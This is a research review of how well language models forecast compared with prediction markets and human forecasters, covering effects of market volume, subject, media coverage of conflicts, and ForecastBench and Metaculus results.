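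The market price would be a better reference because it shows how uncertain each question looked to traders at the time. Heavily traded questions might be more uncertain. In *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026) examined prices in 679 of the 1,000 most traded Polymarket markets from January 2024 to March 2026. They ranked each market by its volume, number of transactions and number of traders, averaged the three ranks, and classed roughly the top quarter as high-attention. They recorded the price a week before resolution and counted it as poor if it was more than 25 percentage points from the outcome.

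| Markets | Poor price a week ahead | Share of markets | Share of money traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| High attention | 19 of 171 | 11% | 35% |
| Lower attention | 145 of 508 | 29% | 27% |

The high-attention group was much easier for traders when each market counts equally, but harder when markets are weighted by money, because a few very large contracts were poorly priced. The 2024 US presidential election accounts for 79% of the money in the 19 poorly priced markets. A week before the vote, traders gave Donald Trump a 67% chance of winning, which counts as a poor price even though he won. They gave Kamala Harris a 73% chance of winning the popular vote, which she lost. Most of the other poorly priced markets were on closely matched sports finals and sudden political events, such as US strikes on Iran.

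Mancino and colleagues call this measure "information quality", which is a little misleading. A price of 50% is always 50 points from the outcome, even when 50% is the best possible forecast, so the measure reflects how many markets were still undecided a week ahead more than how well traders judged them. That still helps in interpreting the volume table. Among very large markets, those with more attention were more often nearly decided, which makes it less likely that heavily traded questions are generally more uncertain. However, all 679 markets would probably fall in the top third of an ordinary sample, so the result can't show whether the pattern holds for smaller markets.

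*Polymarket-v1 Database* reports contrary evidence. Market prices had lower Brier scores, meaning smaller errors, when the spread was wider. The spread is the gap between the prices at which traders can buy and sell, and it tends to be wide in niche markets. Qin and Yang, who compiled the database, think errors were lower because informed specialists dominate niche markets while casual traders go elsewhere. Niche markets could also contain more foregone conclusions. Either way, it would be unsafe to assume how the market price would have scored in each of Li, Li and Cong's thirds.

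### Subject and volume

Li, Li and Cong found that a single model's scores on later questions varied several times as much across subjects as different models' scores varied within one subject. Their entertainment and finance groups had fewer than 20 later questions each, so the most extreme scores may be unreliable.

A market's subject is also closely tied to its trading volume. Mahrous and Di Pietro explained 22% of the variation in volume using a contract's basic features, such as its planned duration, and 51% after adding its subject. A model that did equally well on prominent and obscure markets within every subject could therefore still score differently on the top and bottom thirds by volume. Suppose it scores 0.15 on one subject and 0.22 on a harder one, whatever the volume. If the harder subject makes up 30% of the bottom third and 57% of the top third, the model will score 0.171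 on the bottom third and 0.190 on the top third, a gap of 0.019.

Another test shows how far results can vary by subject even with search. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, gave ten models 150 markets from Kalshi, 30 in each of five categories, and compared them with the market price using a skill score:

skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

Claude Opus 4.5 beat the market on sport (a score of +0.29) and macroeconomics (+0.16), but did worse than the market on science and technology (−0.15), politics (−0.38) and financial markets (−0.61). The 0.90 gap between its best and worst categories is wider than the gap between the highest and lowest overall scores among all ten models (−0.07 and −0.62). Each category has only thirty markets, and Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

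The effect of search varied by subject too. It helped all ten models on macroeconomics, by an average of 0.96, but made seven of them worse on politics. GPT-5.2 almost matched the market on politics without search, at −0.005, but fell to −0.48 with it. The models in Li, Li and Cong's table could not search, so the pattern there might look quite different for models that can.

A fairer test of salience would compare lightly and heavily traded markets within the same subject and period, with similar prices and the same time left until resolution. Each comparison would then include few questions. Dividing 1,500 later questions among nine subjects and three levels of volume gives an average of 56 per group, before matching on price or time.

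### Other comparisons by volume or liquidity

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Performance of Large Language Models in Prediction Markets*, Halldórsson (2026) also split results into thirds by trading volume, this time in a live test. The test covered 53 Polymarket questions from late July to mid-September 2025. Six models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, received a summary of up to 16 news articles and made new forecasts each day. After removing missing answers, Halldórsson compared the remaining 14,099 forecasts with the market price on the same day.

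The market did better than the models in every third. The median difference in Brier score was only 0.003 to 0.005 in the bottom third, depending on the stage of the market's life, and typically above 0.07 in the other two. Halldórsson attributes the smaller gap to prices in thin markets reflecting less information, which reduces the market's advantage over the models.

The bottom third of markets by volume may instead have contained more long shots that everyone forecast correctly, which would fit the figures equally well. Models and markets score almost the same on such questions. If the market gives an event a 1% chance, a model gives it 7%, and it doesn't happen, the model's score is worse by 0.0048. If the market says 10% and the model says 30%, the difference is 0.08. With about 18 markets in each third, a handful of long shots could move the median a long way, and thousands of repeated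 daily forecasts on the same markets do little to reduce that risk. Halldórsson's comparison by volume also measures the models' accuracy relative to the market's, so it doesn't establish whether their own accuracy rose or fell with volume, and its result and Li, Li and Cong's could both be right.

TimeSeek shows that the results of this kind of comparison depend heavily on a market's price and how close it is to closing. Its markets ranged from $5,600 to $41.3 million in volume, but Lee and colleagues did not group them by volume. Claude Opus 4.5 had a skill score of +0.30 when the market price was between 40% and 60%, and −0.69 when it was above 90% or below 10%. It scored +0.17 just after markets opened and −0.83 just before they closed.

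The skill score exaggerates a model's losses in nearly settled markets because it divides by the market's Brier score, which is very small there. If the market's Brier score is 0.02 and the model's is 0.034, the skill score is −0.7, although the Brier scores differ by only 0.014. On toss-ups, where the market scores about 0.25, a skill score of +0.3 is an improvement of 0.075. Still, a model's accuracy relative to the market depends on how uncertain the price is and how long the market has been open. Volume builds up over a market's life, so a comparison by volume that doesn't control for age and price will partly measure their effects.

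Alur and colleagues compared two sets of questions that differed in liquidity, which is how easily people can trade without moving the price. Their forecaster beat the market consensus on ForecastBench's market questions but did worse than the consensus on a set chosen for its liquid markets, scoring 0.126 against 0.111 (lower is better). On the liquid set, a blend that gave the model one third of the weight and the market two thirds scored 0.106, better than either alone. Liquid markets seem to be harder for a model to beat, as they were in Halldórsson's thesis. But the two sets came from different sources and asked about different events. Even if market prices are more accurate on prominent questions, the model could be more accurate, less accurate, or about equally accurate on them.

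## Accuracy on conflicts and actors with little media coverage

Prediction markets rarely list questions about wars that get little press coverage, but conflict databases record the violence in them, so researchers can ask the same question about a neglected war and a famous one. Wars with similar death tolls can get very different amounts of coverage. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), a paper on statistical forecasts of conflict deaths, reports 14,537 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from August 2024 to July 2025, and 17,427 in Israel and the Palestinian territories combined. Yet in Nemkova's data for 2020 to 2026, Congo is among the seven countries with the fewest English-language news articles per recorded conflict event, and Israel has the most.

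Nemkova used this measure, which varies 224-fold across 22 countries, to test whether language models forecast worse where coverage is thin. The test had 660 questions, one for each country in each of the last 30 months of the data. Each question was whether deaths from armed conflict in a named country would exceed 130% of a recent baseline over a named 30-day period. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, answered yes or no. They had no search tool, and the prompt contained no news or figures.

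### Precision, recall and F1

Deaths escalated in only 20% of the test cases, so a forecaster could be right 80% of the time by always saying no, and would never warn anyone. Nemkova therefore used measures that focus on the escalations. Precision is the share of a forecaster's yes answers that turn out to be right. Recall is the share of actual escalations for which the forecaster said yes. F1 combines the two, and higher is better:

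F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose deaths escalate in 6 of 30 months. A forecaster predicts escalation in 10 months and is right in 4 of them. Precision is 4/10 = 0.40, recall is 4/6 = 0.67, and F1 is 0.50. Predicting escalation every month gives a precision of 0.20, a recall of 1, and an F1 of 0.33, while never predicting it gives an F1 of 0.

Like the raw Brier score, F1 depends on the base rate. If deaths escalate in a share b of months, always predicting escalation gives an F1 of 2b/(1 + b), which is 0.40 when b is 25% and about 0.08 when b is 4%. F1 also favours forecasters who predict escalation often, so among those who cannot tell which months will see it, the one who predicts it most often has the highest expected score.

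### Results by coverage

Nemkova called countries under-covered if they had up to 2 articles per conflict event, mid-covered if they had 2 to 10, and over-covered if they had more than 10.

| | Under-covered | Mid-covered | Over-covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 7 | 11 | 4 |
| Test cases | 210 | 330 | 120 |
| Escalations | 53 (25%) | 74 (22%) | 5 (4%) |
| F1, always yes | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 |
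| F1, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 |
| F1, GPT-4o | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 |
| F1, logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 |

Logistic regression is a standard statistical method that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. Nemkova fitted it to data from earlier months. The inputs were eleven figures about the violence in the weeks before each forecast, such as total deaths and whether they were rising, and did not include the country's name.

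Llama answered yes to all 210 questions about under-covered countries, so its scores there match the always-yes rule. GPT-4o answered no to all 120 questions about over-covered countries and missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the models categorise countries instead of forecasting and, with weaker support, that people in neglected conflicts get a different and worse kind of AI forecast.

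Both models' F1 is far lower in the over-covered countries than elsewhere, but this doesn't show that they forecast neglected wars better. Escalations were much rarer in the over-covered tier, which also lowered the always-yes rule's F1 from 0.403 to 0.080. Compared with that rule, Llama's F1 was equal in the under-covered tier and 0.020 higher in the other two. GPT-4o's was 0.080 lower in both the under-covered and over-covered tiers and 0.010 lower in the middle tier. Neither model became steadily less accurate as coverage fell.

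The over-covered tier is also too small to support firm conclusions. Four of its five escalations were in Iran and one was in Israel, while Belarus and Poland had none. If GPT-4o had made a single, correct prediction of escalation in that tier, its F1 would have been 0.33 instead of 0, slightly above its score for under-covered countries.

F1 also gives low scores to cautious forecasters, even when they are usually right. No country had escalations in more than 12 of its 30 test months. A forecaster who knew every country's exact escalation rate but nothing about particular months, and who predicted escalation only when it was more likely than not, would have said no to all 660 questions. This forecaster would have been right 80% of the time but scored an F1 of 0. The published precision and recall imply that the regression was right about 65% of the time, GPT-4o 59% and Llama 44%. If Nemkova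 had asked for probabilities, the answers would have shown whether GPT-4o gave an escalation in Iran a 5% or a 45% chance.

### The same answer every month

The results for individual countries imply that Llama gave the same answer in all 30 months for 18 of the 22 countries. The answer was always yes for 13 countries (the seven under-covered ones, Haiti, Israel, Mali, Palestine, Sudan and Ukraine) and always no for five (Belarus, Colombia, Lebanon, Mexico and Poland). Ukraine had the most articles of any country in the study and Israel had the most per event, so a lack of coverage cannot fully explain the constant yes answers.

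The models' predictions seem to follow a country's reputation for violence, which is a poor guide to whether the violence is about to increase. Myanmar has been in a civil war for years, and both models predicted escalation there every time, but deaths escalated in only 3 of the 30 months. They never predicted escalation in Lebanon, where deaths escalated in 8 of the 30 months.

GPT-4o varied its answers in five of the seven under-covered countries (the Central African Republic, Congo, Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen), but its yes answers were no more accurate than random guesses. They were right 22% of the time, while deaths escalated in 27% of all months in those countries.

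A rough calculation can separate skill at picking countries from skill at picking months. If each model had given the same number of yes answers for each country, but in randomly chosen months, Llama would have caught about 109 of the 132 escalations on average, and GPT-4o about 70. Llama actually caught 110 and GPT-4o caught 68, so neither model showed any skill at picking the months in which violence would escalate.

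Probably no forecaster could have done much better with the same prompt. The test months ran from September 2023 to February 2026, and most of them came after both models' training text ended. A model given only the word "Somalia" and a month it has never read about has no information that would justify different answers for March and June. Nemkova's main test therefore measures what a model associates with a country, and cannot show whether the model would predict an escalation if it had current information.

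### Country stereotypes outside forecasting

Researchers have found similar associations when they ask models to judge countries. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models favoured Western industrialised countries on credibility and on resilience in humanitarian crises, and judged Africa and parts of Asia more negatively. But they rated major powers, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom, as more likely to breach international law, so famous countries can evidently be stereotyped too. Both patterns were much the same in English, Russian and Chinese prompts.

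Models also tend to know less about some of the regions that the English-language press neglects. *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual questions whose answers are lists, found that models of every family and size did worst on African and Asian subjects. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) found that models' accuracy in checking factual claims was on average 29.5% higher for the Global North than for the Global South. Even with retrieval, the models were least accurate on the three Global South regions, except in one test where their accuracy was one percentage point lower for Europe than for the Middle East.

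But the disadvantage doesn't extend to every kind of question. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) tested models' knowledge of time and place, with the hypothesis that they would do better on Western countries. Llama3-70B instead did best on questions that included African countries, and significantly worse on North American cities. These studies all tested facts or judgements, so they can suggest possible reasons for forecasting errors without showing that those errors occur.

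### Adding event counts to the prompt

To check whether the models had only lacked data, Nemkova repeated the test, this time including the number of conflict events in each of three earlier months in the prompt.

| F1 | Under-covered | Mid-covered | Over-covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, country name only | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 |
| Llama, with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 |
| GPT-4o, country name only | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 |
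| GPT-4o, with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 |

The scores rose only in the over-covered tier, which had five escalations. Nemkova concludes that the problem is how the models interpret data, not a lack of data, and notes that the regression also used figures from ACLED, the conflict database. The regression's overall F1 was 0.402, compared with 0.168 for GPT-4o with event counts.

However, the regression had much better data. It received the number of deaths in the weeks immediately before the forecast period, including the baseline that deaths had to exceed. The models received counts of events, which can rise while deaths fall, and those counts ended before those final weeks. Nemkova also weighted the regression so that the rare escalations mattered as much in fitting it as all the other months together. This weighting makes a regression predict escalation more often, which tends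 to raise F1.

Recent death counts are useful even in a simple rule, which predicts yes if deaths in the latest 14 days were more than 30% higher than in the previous 14. In the under-covered countries, 33% of the rule's yes predictions were correct, compared with 29% for the regression and 25% for always predicting yes.

The fall in Llama's F1 for under-covered countries looks less bad when precision and recall are considered separately. With event counts, Llama answered yes about 70 times instead of 210, and its precision, the share of yes answers that were right, rose from 25% to 30%. An aid agency that could respond to only a few warnings might prefer the smaller set. But GPT-4o's precision in the same countries fell from 22% to 19%. In the mid-covered tier, both models' yes answers were right less often than random ones would have been, so the event counts seem to have been misleading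 there.

Results for individual countries moved in opposite directions. For Myanmar, the least covered country, GPT-4o with event counts caught all three escalations and raised only two false alarms. For Congo, it caught none of the seven escalations. Given only the country's name, it had caught six, but only by predicting an escalation in 29 of 30 months.

Nemkova uses the regression to rule out the alternative explanation that wars in under-covered countries are simply harder to forecast. Nemkova argues that the regression would then have failed there too, but its F1 was about the same in all three tiers. Compared with the base rate, however, the regression did worst in the under-covered countries. When it predicted escalation there, it was right 29% of the time, and deaths escalated in 25% of months. The corresponding figures were 33% and 22% in the mid-covered tier, and 23% and 4% in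 the over-covered tier. Recent deaths may predict the following month's deaths less well in under-covered wars, or the records of those wars may be less complete. Some of language models' apparent weakness on these wars could therefore affect any forecaster who uses the same data.

### More data and different instructions

Nemkova and Indukuri (2026), in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, gave the same two models much more information, including recent conflict statistics, social and economic indicators, and the forecasts of two statistical models. For 310 cases from Ethiopia, Myanmar, Somalia, Sudan and Ukraine, they asked whether deaths would exceed 130% of the baseline over the next 14 days.

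Deaths escalated in 21% of cases. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in almost every case and caught 1 of the 65 escalations, for an F1 of 0.028. Llama had predicted escalation for every question about Myanmar when it received only the country's name, but in this test it missed all of Myanmar's escalations in three separate runs. Its overall F1 was 0.278, below the roughly 0.35 it would have scored by always predicting escalation.

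Llama's lowest F1 scores were for Myanmar (0.000), Ethiopia (0.148) and Ukraine (0.167), and its highest was for Somalia (0.427). This order does not match media coverage, which is much heavier for Ukraine than for Somalia. But Somalia had the most escalations, which makes a high F1 easier to achieve.

Llama's answers also changed when the instructions did. In one version, the model had to name the kind of uncertainty it faced and then follow a matching instruction, such as comparing its sources or giving more weight to recent evidence. Its F1 rose to 0.353 for Myanmar and 0.500 for Ukraine. Choosing the kind of uncertainty at random worked nearly as well, with scores of 0.316 and 0.432. The Myanmar cases included only 8 escalations, and the method did not significantly improve results in 12 other countries, so it is far from a reliable remedy. But a model that switches from always yes to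 always no on the same country probably doesn't have a fixed belief about it, though its tendency to give the same answer for every month may be more stable.

### Adding news about neglected wars

If models lack current information about neglected wars, searching for news should help, provided there is some coverage to find. Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, asked GPT-4 and Llama-2 for monthly forecasts of conflict deaths in five countries from 2020 to 2024. The models made forecasts first from memory alone, then with summaries of retrieved news from the previous three months, along with weekly death counts.

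The table shows GPT-4's average error in the number of deaths per month, so lower is better.

| Country | From memory | With news and death counts |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 218 | 94 |
| Iran | 176 | 97 |
| Ethiopia | 447 | 447 |
| Sudan | 513 | 518 |
| Somalia | 326 | 363 |

The published results seem to contain copying errors. Every figure for Ethiopia is identical with and without news, and GPT-4's figures for Israel with news match Llama-2's figures without it to the last decimal place. Taken at face value, the results fit the idea that search helps only where there is plenty to find, since Israel and Iran have far more articles per conflict event than the three African countries.

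Iran is therefore the only usable example of a clear improvement in the death estimates. Even there, GPT-4's accuracy in predicting whether the conflict would escalate, ease, stay stable or remain peaceful fell from 47% to 34%. The comparison would need repeating before anyone relied on it.

A search tool may also miss local reporting, which may be the only coverage of a war that foreign journalists ignore. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) found that language models used less local and less diverse news than search engines did.

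### Rare actors in the same conflict

Media coverage varies between the participants in a conflict as well as between countries. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Temporal Event Forecasting* (Chang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) examined this variation using events from 3,692 news articles about the Middle East. Each question described an event with one participant missing, such as the party Pakistan's foreign ministry would cooperate with economically, and offered six possible answers. The researchers grouped the questions by how often the correct participant appeared in their data.

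Chang and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with LoGo, a method that learns from a graph of past events showing who did what to whom. LoGo was more accurate overall, at 40% compared with 32% to 35% for GPT-3.5. But it was much less accurate on rare actors than on common ones, and less accurate than GPT-3.5 on the rare ones. They think LoGo had simply learned which actors appeared most often. GPT-3.5 was not trained on this dataset, so it could not have learned those frequencies, and it may have had information about actors that the dataset rarely mentioned.

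Retrieval brought some of the bias back. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 27% with no history to 35% when it first selected relevant actors and then received past events involving them. But this version also had the widest gap between common and rare participants of any language-model version, which an average score would have hidden. Chang and colleagues suspect that the retrieval step itself favours popular actors.

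This experiment is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-3.5 is several generations old. The data also had errors. GPT-4 extracted the events from the articles, and only 73% were correct in a sample checked by people. The researchers measured rarity within their own collection, so a world-famous organisation could count as rare if it seldom appeared in those articles. Still, the result shows that a method trained on past events can be more biased towards prominent actors than a general language model.

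### Newer models and statistical baselines

Current models can search the web and reason for longer, but tests that include neglected countries tend to report a single score across all countries. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tested an agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro on ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025. The agent searched the web in several steps, keeping a written summary of the evidence and a probability that it updated at each step. It did well on the ACLED questions, but so did a baseline that used no language model and predicted the historical base rate for each type of question.

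Murphy explains that these questions are easy because their base rates are so extreme. The base rate is zero to two decimal places for questions about whether a kind of violence will increase tenfold, and 23% for questions about whether it will increase at all compared with a recent average. An agent could therefore get a good Brier score without knowing anything about the country. Murphy gives no results by country or coverage, so the test does not show whether web search worked as well for Niger as for Ukraine. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* argues that questions from templates like these measure the ability to predict a few specific data series more than general forecasting skill.

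For subjects with good records but few articles, a statistical forecast is a natural starting point, and a language model may still improve it. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested this on 72 ACLED questions. They averaged forecasts from several standard statistical methods, then combined the result with forecasts from four open language models that had no search tool, weighting each source by its accuracy on earlier questions. The Brier score improved from 0.155 to 0.149, but with so few questions the gain could easily be chance. On 78 questions about temperatures at French weather stations, adding the language models barely changed the score, from 0.1501 to 0.1500.

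Murphy left the language model out of the weather questions because it handled seasonal data badly. Instead, a simple statistical method made the forecasts by looking for similar past cases. The model's weakness here has little to do with salience, because weather stations have plenty of data and the model's difficulty is with reading a long column of numbers.

Disease forecasting also needs methods that work without much text. *Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) describes a model that draws on data about places. The model gave 4 to 8 weeks' warning of cholera hotspots in Congo when combined with historical records. *EpiGuard* (2026) describes a disease-warning system that adapts to whether evidence is absent, sparse or abundant. It uses a language model to assess the evidence and a pool of statistical models to make projections, because no single one did best in every setting.

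## Comparing AI with human forecasters on popular and neglected questions

Someone who wants a forecast about riots in Niger has to choose between a model and whatever human forecast is available. That choice depends on the model's relative accuracy, meaning how it compares with people on the same questions, as well as on its absolute accuracy, meaning its own Brier score. The two can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example:

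| Brier score (lower is better) | Model | Crowd | Crowd minus model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular questions | 0.15 | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Neglected questions | 0.20 | 0.22 | +0.02 |

The model's score is 0.05 worse on neglected questions than on popular ones, but the crowd's is 0.11 worse, so the crowd-anchored score in the last column rises. On neglected questions, a user should trust the model less but still prefer it to the crowd.

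People may well be less accurate on questions that few of them care about, because research takes time. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a skilled trader may need several hours to find a mispriced market and several more to work out what to bet, for a stake of a few thousand dollars. An AI system can do the same work on hundreds of markets a week. De Neufville (2026) recounts in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that an agent from the forecasting company Preseen read Amharic election results in PDF files from Ethiopia's election board to answer one Metaculus question. Few people would do that for a forecasting tournament. De Neufville works with Preseen, but the example is a plausible case of a model losing less accuracy than people do on a neglected question, provided that the records exist.

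### How much accuracy small crowds lose

Averaging forecasts cancels some of the individual errors. Suppose that people's forecasts vary independently around the average of a very large crowd, with a standard deviation of σ. The expected Brier score of the mean of n forecasts is then worse than the very large crowd's by σ²/n. If σ is 0.2, the difference is 0.008 with 5 forecasters, 0.004 with 10 and 0.0004 with 100.

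The differences on Metaculus are larger. In Rethink Priorities' *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, Charles Dillon estimated that each doubling of the number of forecasters is associated with a Brier score about 0.012 lower. By that estimate, a crowd of 10 would score about 0.04 worse than a crowd of 100, compared with a difference of 0.004 from averaging alone. Some of the difference probably comes from the questions, since people may prefer to forecast easy ones.

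Resampling reduces this problem by comparing crowds of different sizes on the same question. For Metaculus questions with at least 150 early forecasters, one can draw thousands of random groups of 5, 10, 20 or more and score each group's combined forecast. Larger groups still do better on average, but the gains shrink with size, and beyond about 30 forecasters the scores become only slightly steadier. This method probably still overstates the benefit of size, because a small group is more likely to miss the latest forecasts, which tend to be the best informed.

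Having few forecasters therefore seems to reduce accuracy, but probably by much less than the 0.11 in the invented example. For a drop that large, the questions would also have to be harder or the forecasters weaker. Among Metaculus questions with more than 100 forecasters, larger crowds don't seem to be more accurate early on, possibly because hot political topics attract inexperienced people.

The evidence from prediction markets is mixed. Liquid markets were harder for Bridgewater's system to beat, but Polymarket prices had smaller errors in markets with wide spreads, which tend to be niche. Lee and colleagues found that four of their ten models, using web search, beat Kalshi prices just after markets opened, but none did just before they closed. They suggest that early prices reflect few traders. But traders also learn more as the deadline approaches, however many there are. In *The Copier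 Line*, Dominus (2026) found that the score of market prices on 3,175 ForecastBench questions improved from 0.0843 to 0.0767 over ten days. A comparison of young, thin markets with old, busy ones will therefore reflect the effect of time as well as any effect of trading activity.

### Professionals and bots on Metaculus

Metaculus's FutureEval series is the cleanest regular contest between people and AI systems. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 design. Ten professional forecasters had three days for each of 99 questions and could discuss them with one another. Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. The bot team was the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions, so luck on the 99 shared questions did not affect which bots were chosen. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities.

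The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to whatever happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals give an event a 70% chance, the bots give it 57%, and it happens, the bots score about −20. If the bots gave it 69.8% instead, they would score about −0.3.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
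|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

The bots closed nearly all the gap within a year. The last interval in the table is calculated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson gives for the summer difference. The summer estimate is closer to zero than the spring one but less precise, so it is consistent with a modest lead for either the bots or the human forecasters.

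Parity also holds only for the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer. Among individuals, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

Neither analysis separates popular questions from neglected ones. Typical spring questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to go public, were about well-known companies. Splitting the 99 spring questions by popularity would not have revealed much, because their scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points. If Metaculus had divided them into thirds, chance alone could have produced a gap of about 9 points between the most and least popular.

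The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest, open to both people and bots, with about fifty questions, such as who would win Nepal's elections. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and Preseen's AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten. The summer Cup was still under way on 20 August, when a bot called laertes led the best human by 661 points to 621 and bots held five of the top ten places. These rankings are noisy. When Astral Codex Ten compared the two Cups in July, only two humans and two bots from the spring top ten were in the summer top ten, and another successful spring bot had dropped to 40th. De Neufville calls such results closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

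### Two kinds of question on ForecastBench

ForecastBench allows an indirect test of salience. Half of its questions are actively traded ones that people chose to ask on forecasting platforms. The other half come from data series, such as the number of protests in Niger or a particular chess player's rating, whether or not the public is interested in them.

In July 2024, Karger and colleagues had superforecasters, members of the public and language models answer the same sample of 200 questions. The table gives their Brier scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate model.

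| Forecaster | Data-series questions | Market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.118 | 0.074 |
| Public (median) | 0.153 | 0.089 |
| Claude, without market prices | 0.138 | 0.133 |
| Claude, with market prices | 0.138 | 0.107 |

Without market prices, Claude did only 0.005 worse on the data-series questions than on the market questions, while the public did 0.064 worse. As a result, Claude beat the public by 0.015 on the data-series questions but lost to it by 0.044 on the market questions. Claude also trailed the superforecasters by less on the data-series questions (0.020) than on the market questions (0.059).

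Some of this contrast comes from the test's design. When a market question had not yet resolved, the researchers scored forecasts against the latest crowd forecast instead of the outcome, which favored anyone who agreed with the crowd. The human forecasters could also see the market price. Dominus quotes one superforecaster who explained a forecast by saying that the current price of 36% seemed about right. It is therefore fairer to compare the humans with the version of Claude that also received prices. That version still did worse than the public on market questions, by 0.018, so the pattern remains, although there were only 76 market questions.

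Later systems caught up in the same order. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that AI systems matched superforecasters on data-series questions in May 2026. By mid-July, a system from Cassi AI had become the first named entry to rank above superforecasters on market questions. By then, 17 entries also ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard for data-series questions only.

The institute based its finding of overall parity in July on tests that failed to detect a difference. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that a gap at least that large would appear about 14% of the time between equally accurate forecasters. That result is compatible with both parity and a small advantage for the superforecasters.

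Models probably do relatively well on the data-series questions because these are obscure but rich in data. The prompt gives the current value, and the databases hold past values that show how often a series rises or falls. The institute suggests that language models are especially well suited to looking up large amounts of data and working out base rates. Astral Codex Ten describes a similar pattern in tournaments, rating the bots very slightly better than top humans in finance and very slightly worse elsewhere.

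A shortage of human forecasters on some questions is an unlikely explanation. The organisers assigned questions to the participants, so at least 40 members of the public answered each one. They may still have put less effort into subjects they knew nothing about.

The two question types also track salience only roughly. ForecastBench draws equally from its sources, so conflict counts make up only about a fifth of the data-series questions. Others concern share prices or US inflation expectations, which many people follow closely. Some market questions also depend mainly on records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites two, whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record and whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. The comparison is fair evidence that models can compete with human forecasters on neglected subjects with good records. It doesn't show how they would do on the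 disputed chieftaincy, for which no records exist.

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, also objects to the parity finding because the human scores come from a single round in July 2024. Newer models have answered different questions, so the institute adjusts statistically for question difficulty. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone. This is somewhat overstated, because Karger and colleagues let them see one another's forecasts and discuss the questions for roughly the second half of a nine-day exercise. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also reports the complaint that AI developers can make multiple attempts.

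### Copying the crowd

Popular questions usually have a human forecast, such as a market price, that a model can copy. Suppose a model's own forecasts would score 0.16 on both popular and neglected questions, where lower is better. On the popular questions, it copies a market price that scores 0.10, closing a gap of 0.06 with the crowd. It finds no price for the neglected questions, so it scores 0.16 there. The difference between the two scores comes from copying, but a researcher might mistake it for worse reasoning about obscure subjects.

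ForecastBench's tournament prompts include the market price, so models can easily copy it. Bastani and colleagues report that GPT-4.5 gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and that half of its forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price.

ForecastBench also runs its own basic models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. Dominus compared 2,916 such pairs. The results are on a scale called the Brier Index, which converts back into ordinary Brier scores:

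| Forecaster | Brier Index (higher is better) | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 | 0.250 |
| Typical model without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Typical model with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| The price itself | 70.9 | 0.085 |

These models were barely better than a coin toss without the market price in the prompt, and even with it they did worse than if they had simply repeated it. Most of their apparent skill on market questions therefore came from the human forecast they were given. They were basic models without search tools, so the result is weaker evidence about more elaborate systems such as Cassi's.

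Dominus also tested 527 ForecastBench entries, including the superforecasters, against the market price. After adjusting for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than it and none did significantly better. The comparison is slightly harsher than Dominus's summary suggests, because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, while the prompts gave a price from ten days earlier. Some of the 442 may have matched that earlier price.

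The two strongest entries were Cassi's system, with a crowd-anchored score of +0.022, and the superforecasters, with +0.017. Each would count as a significant win if it were the only entry tested, and Dominus argues for treating them that way because other people had singled them out beforehand. But the two entries answered different questions, and the superforecasters' score is based on 57 questions.

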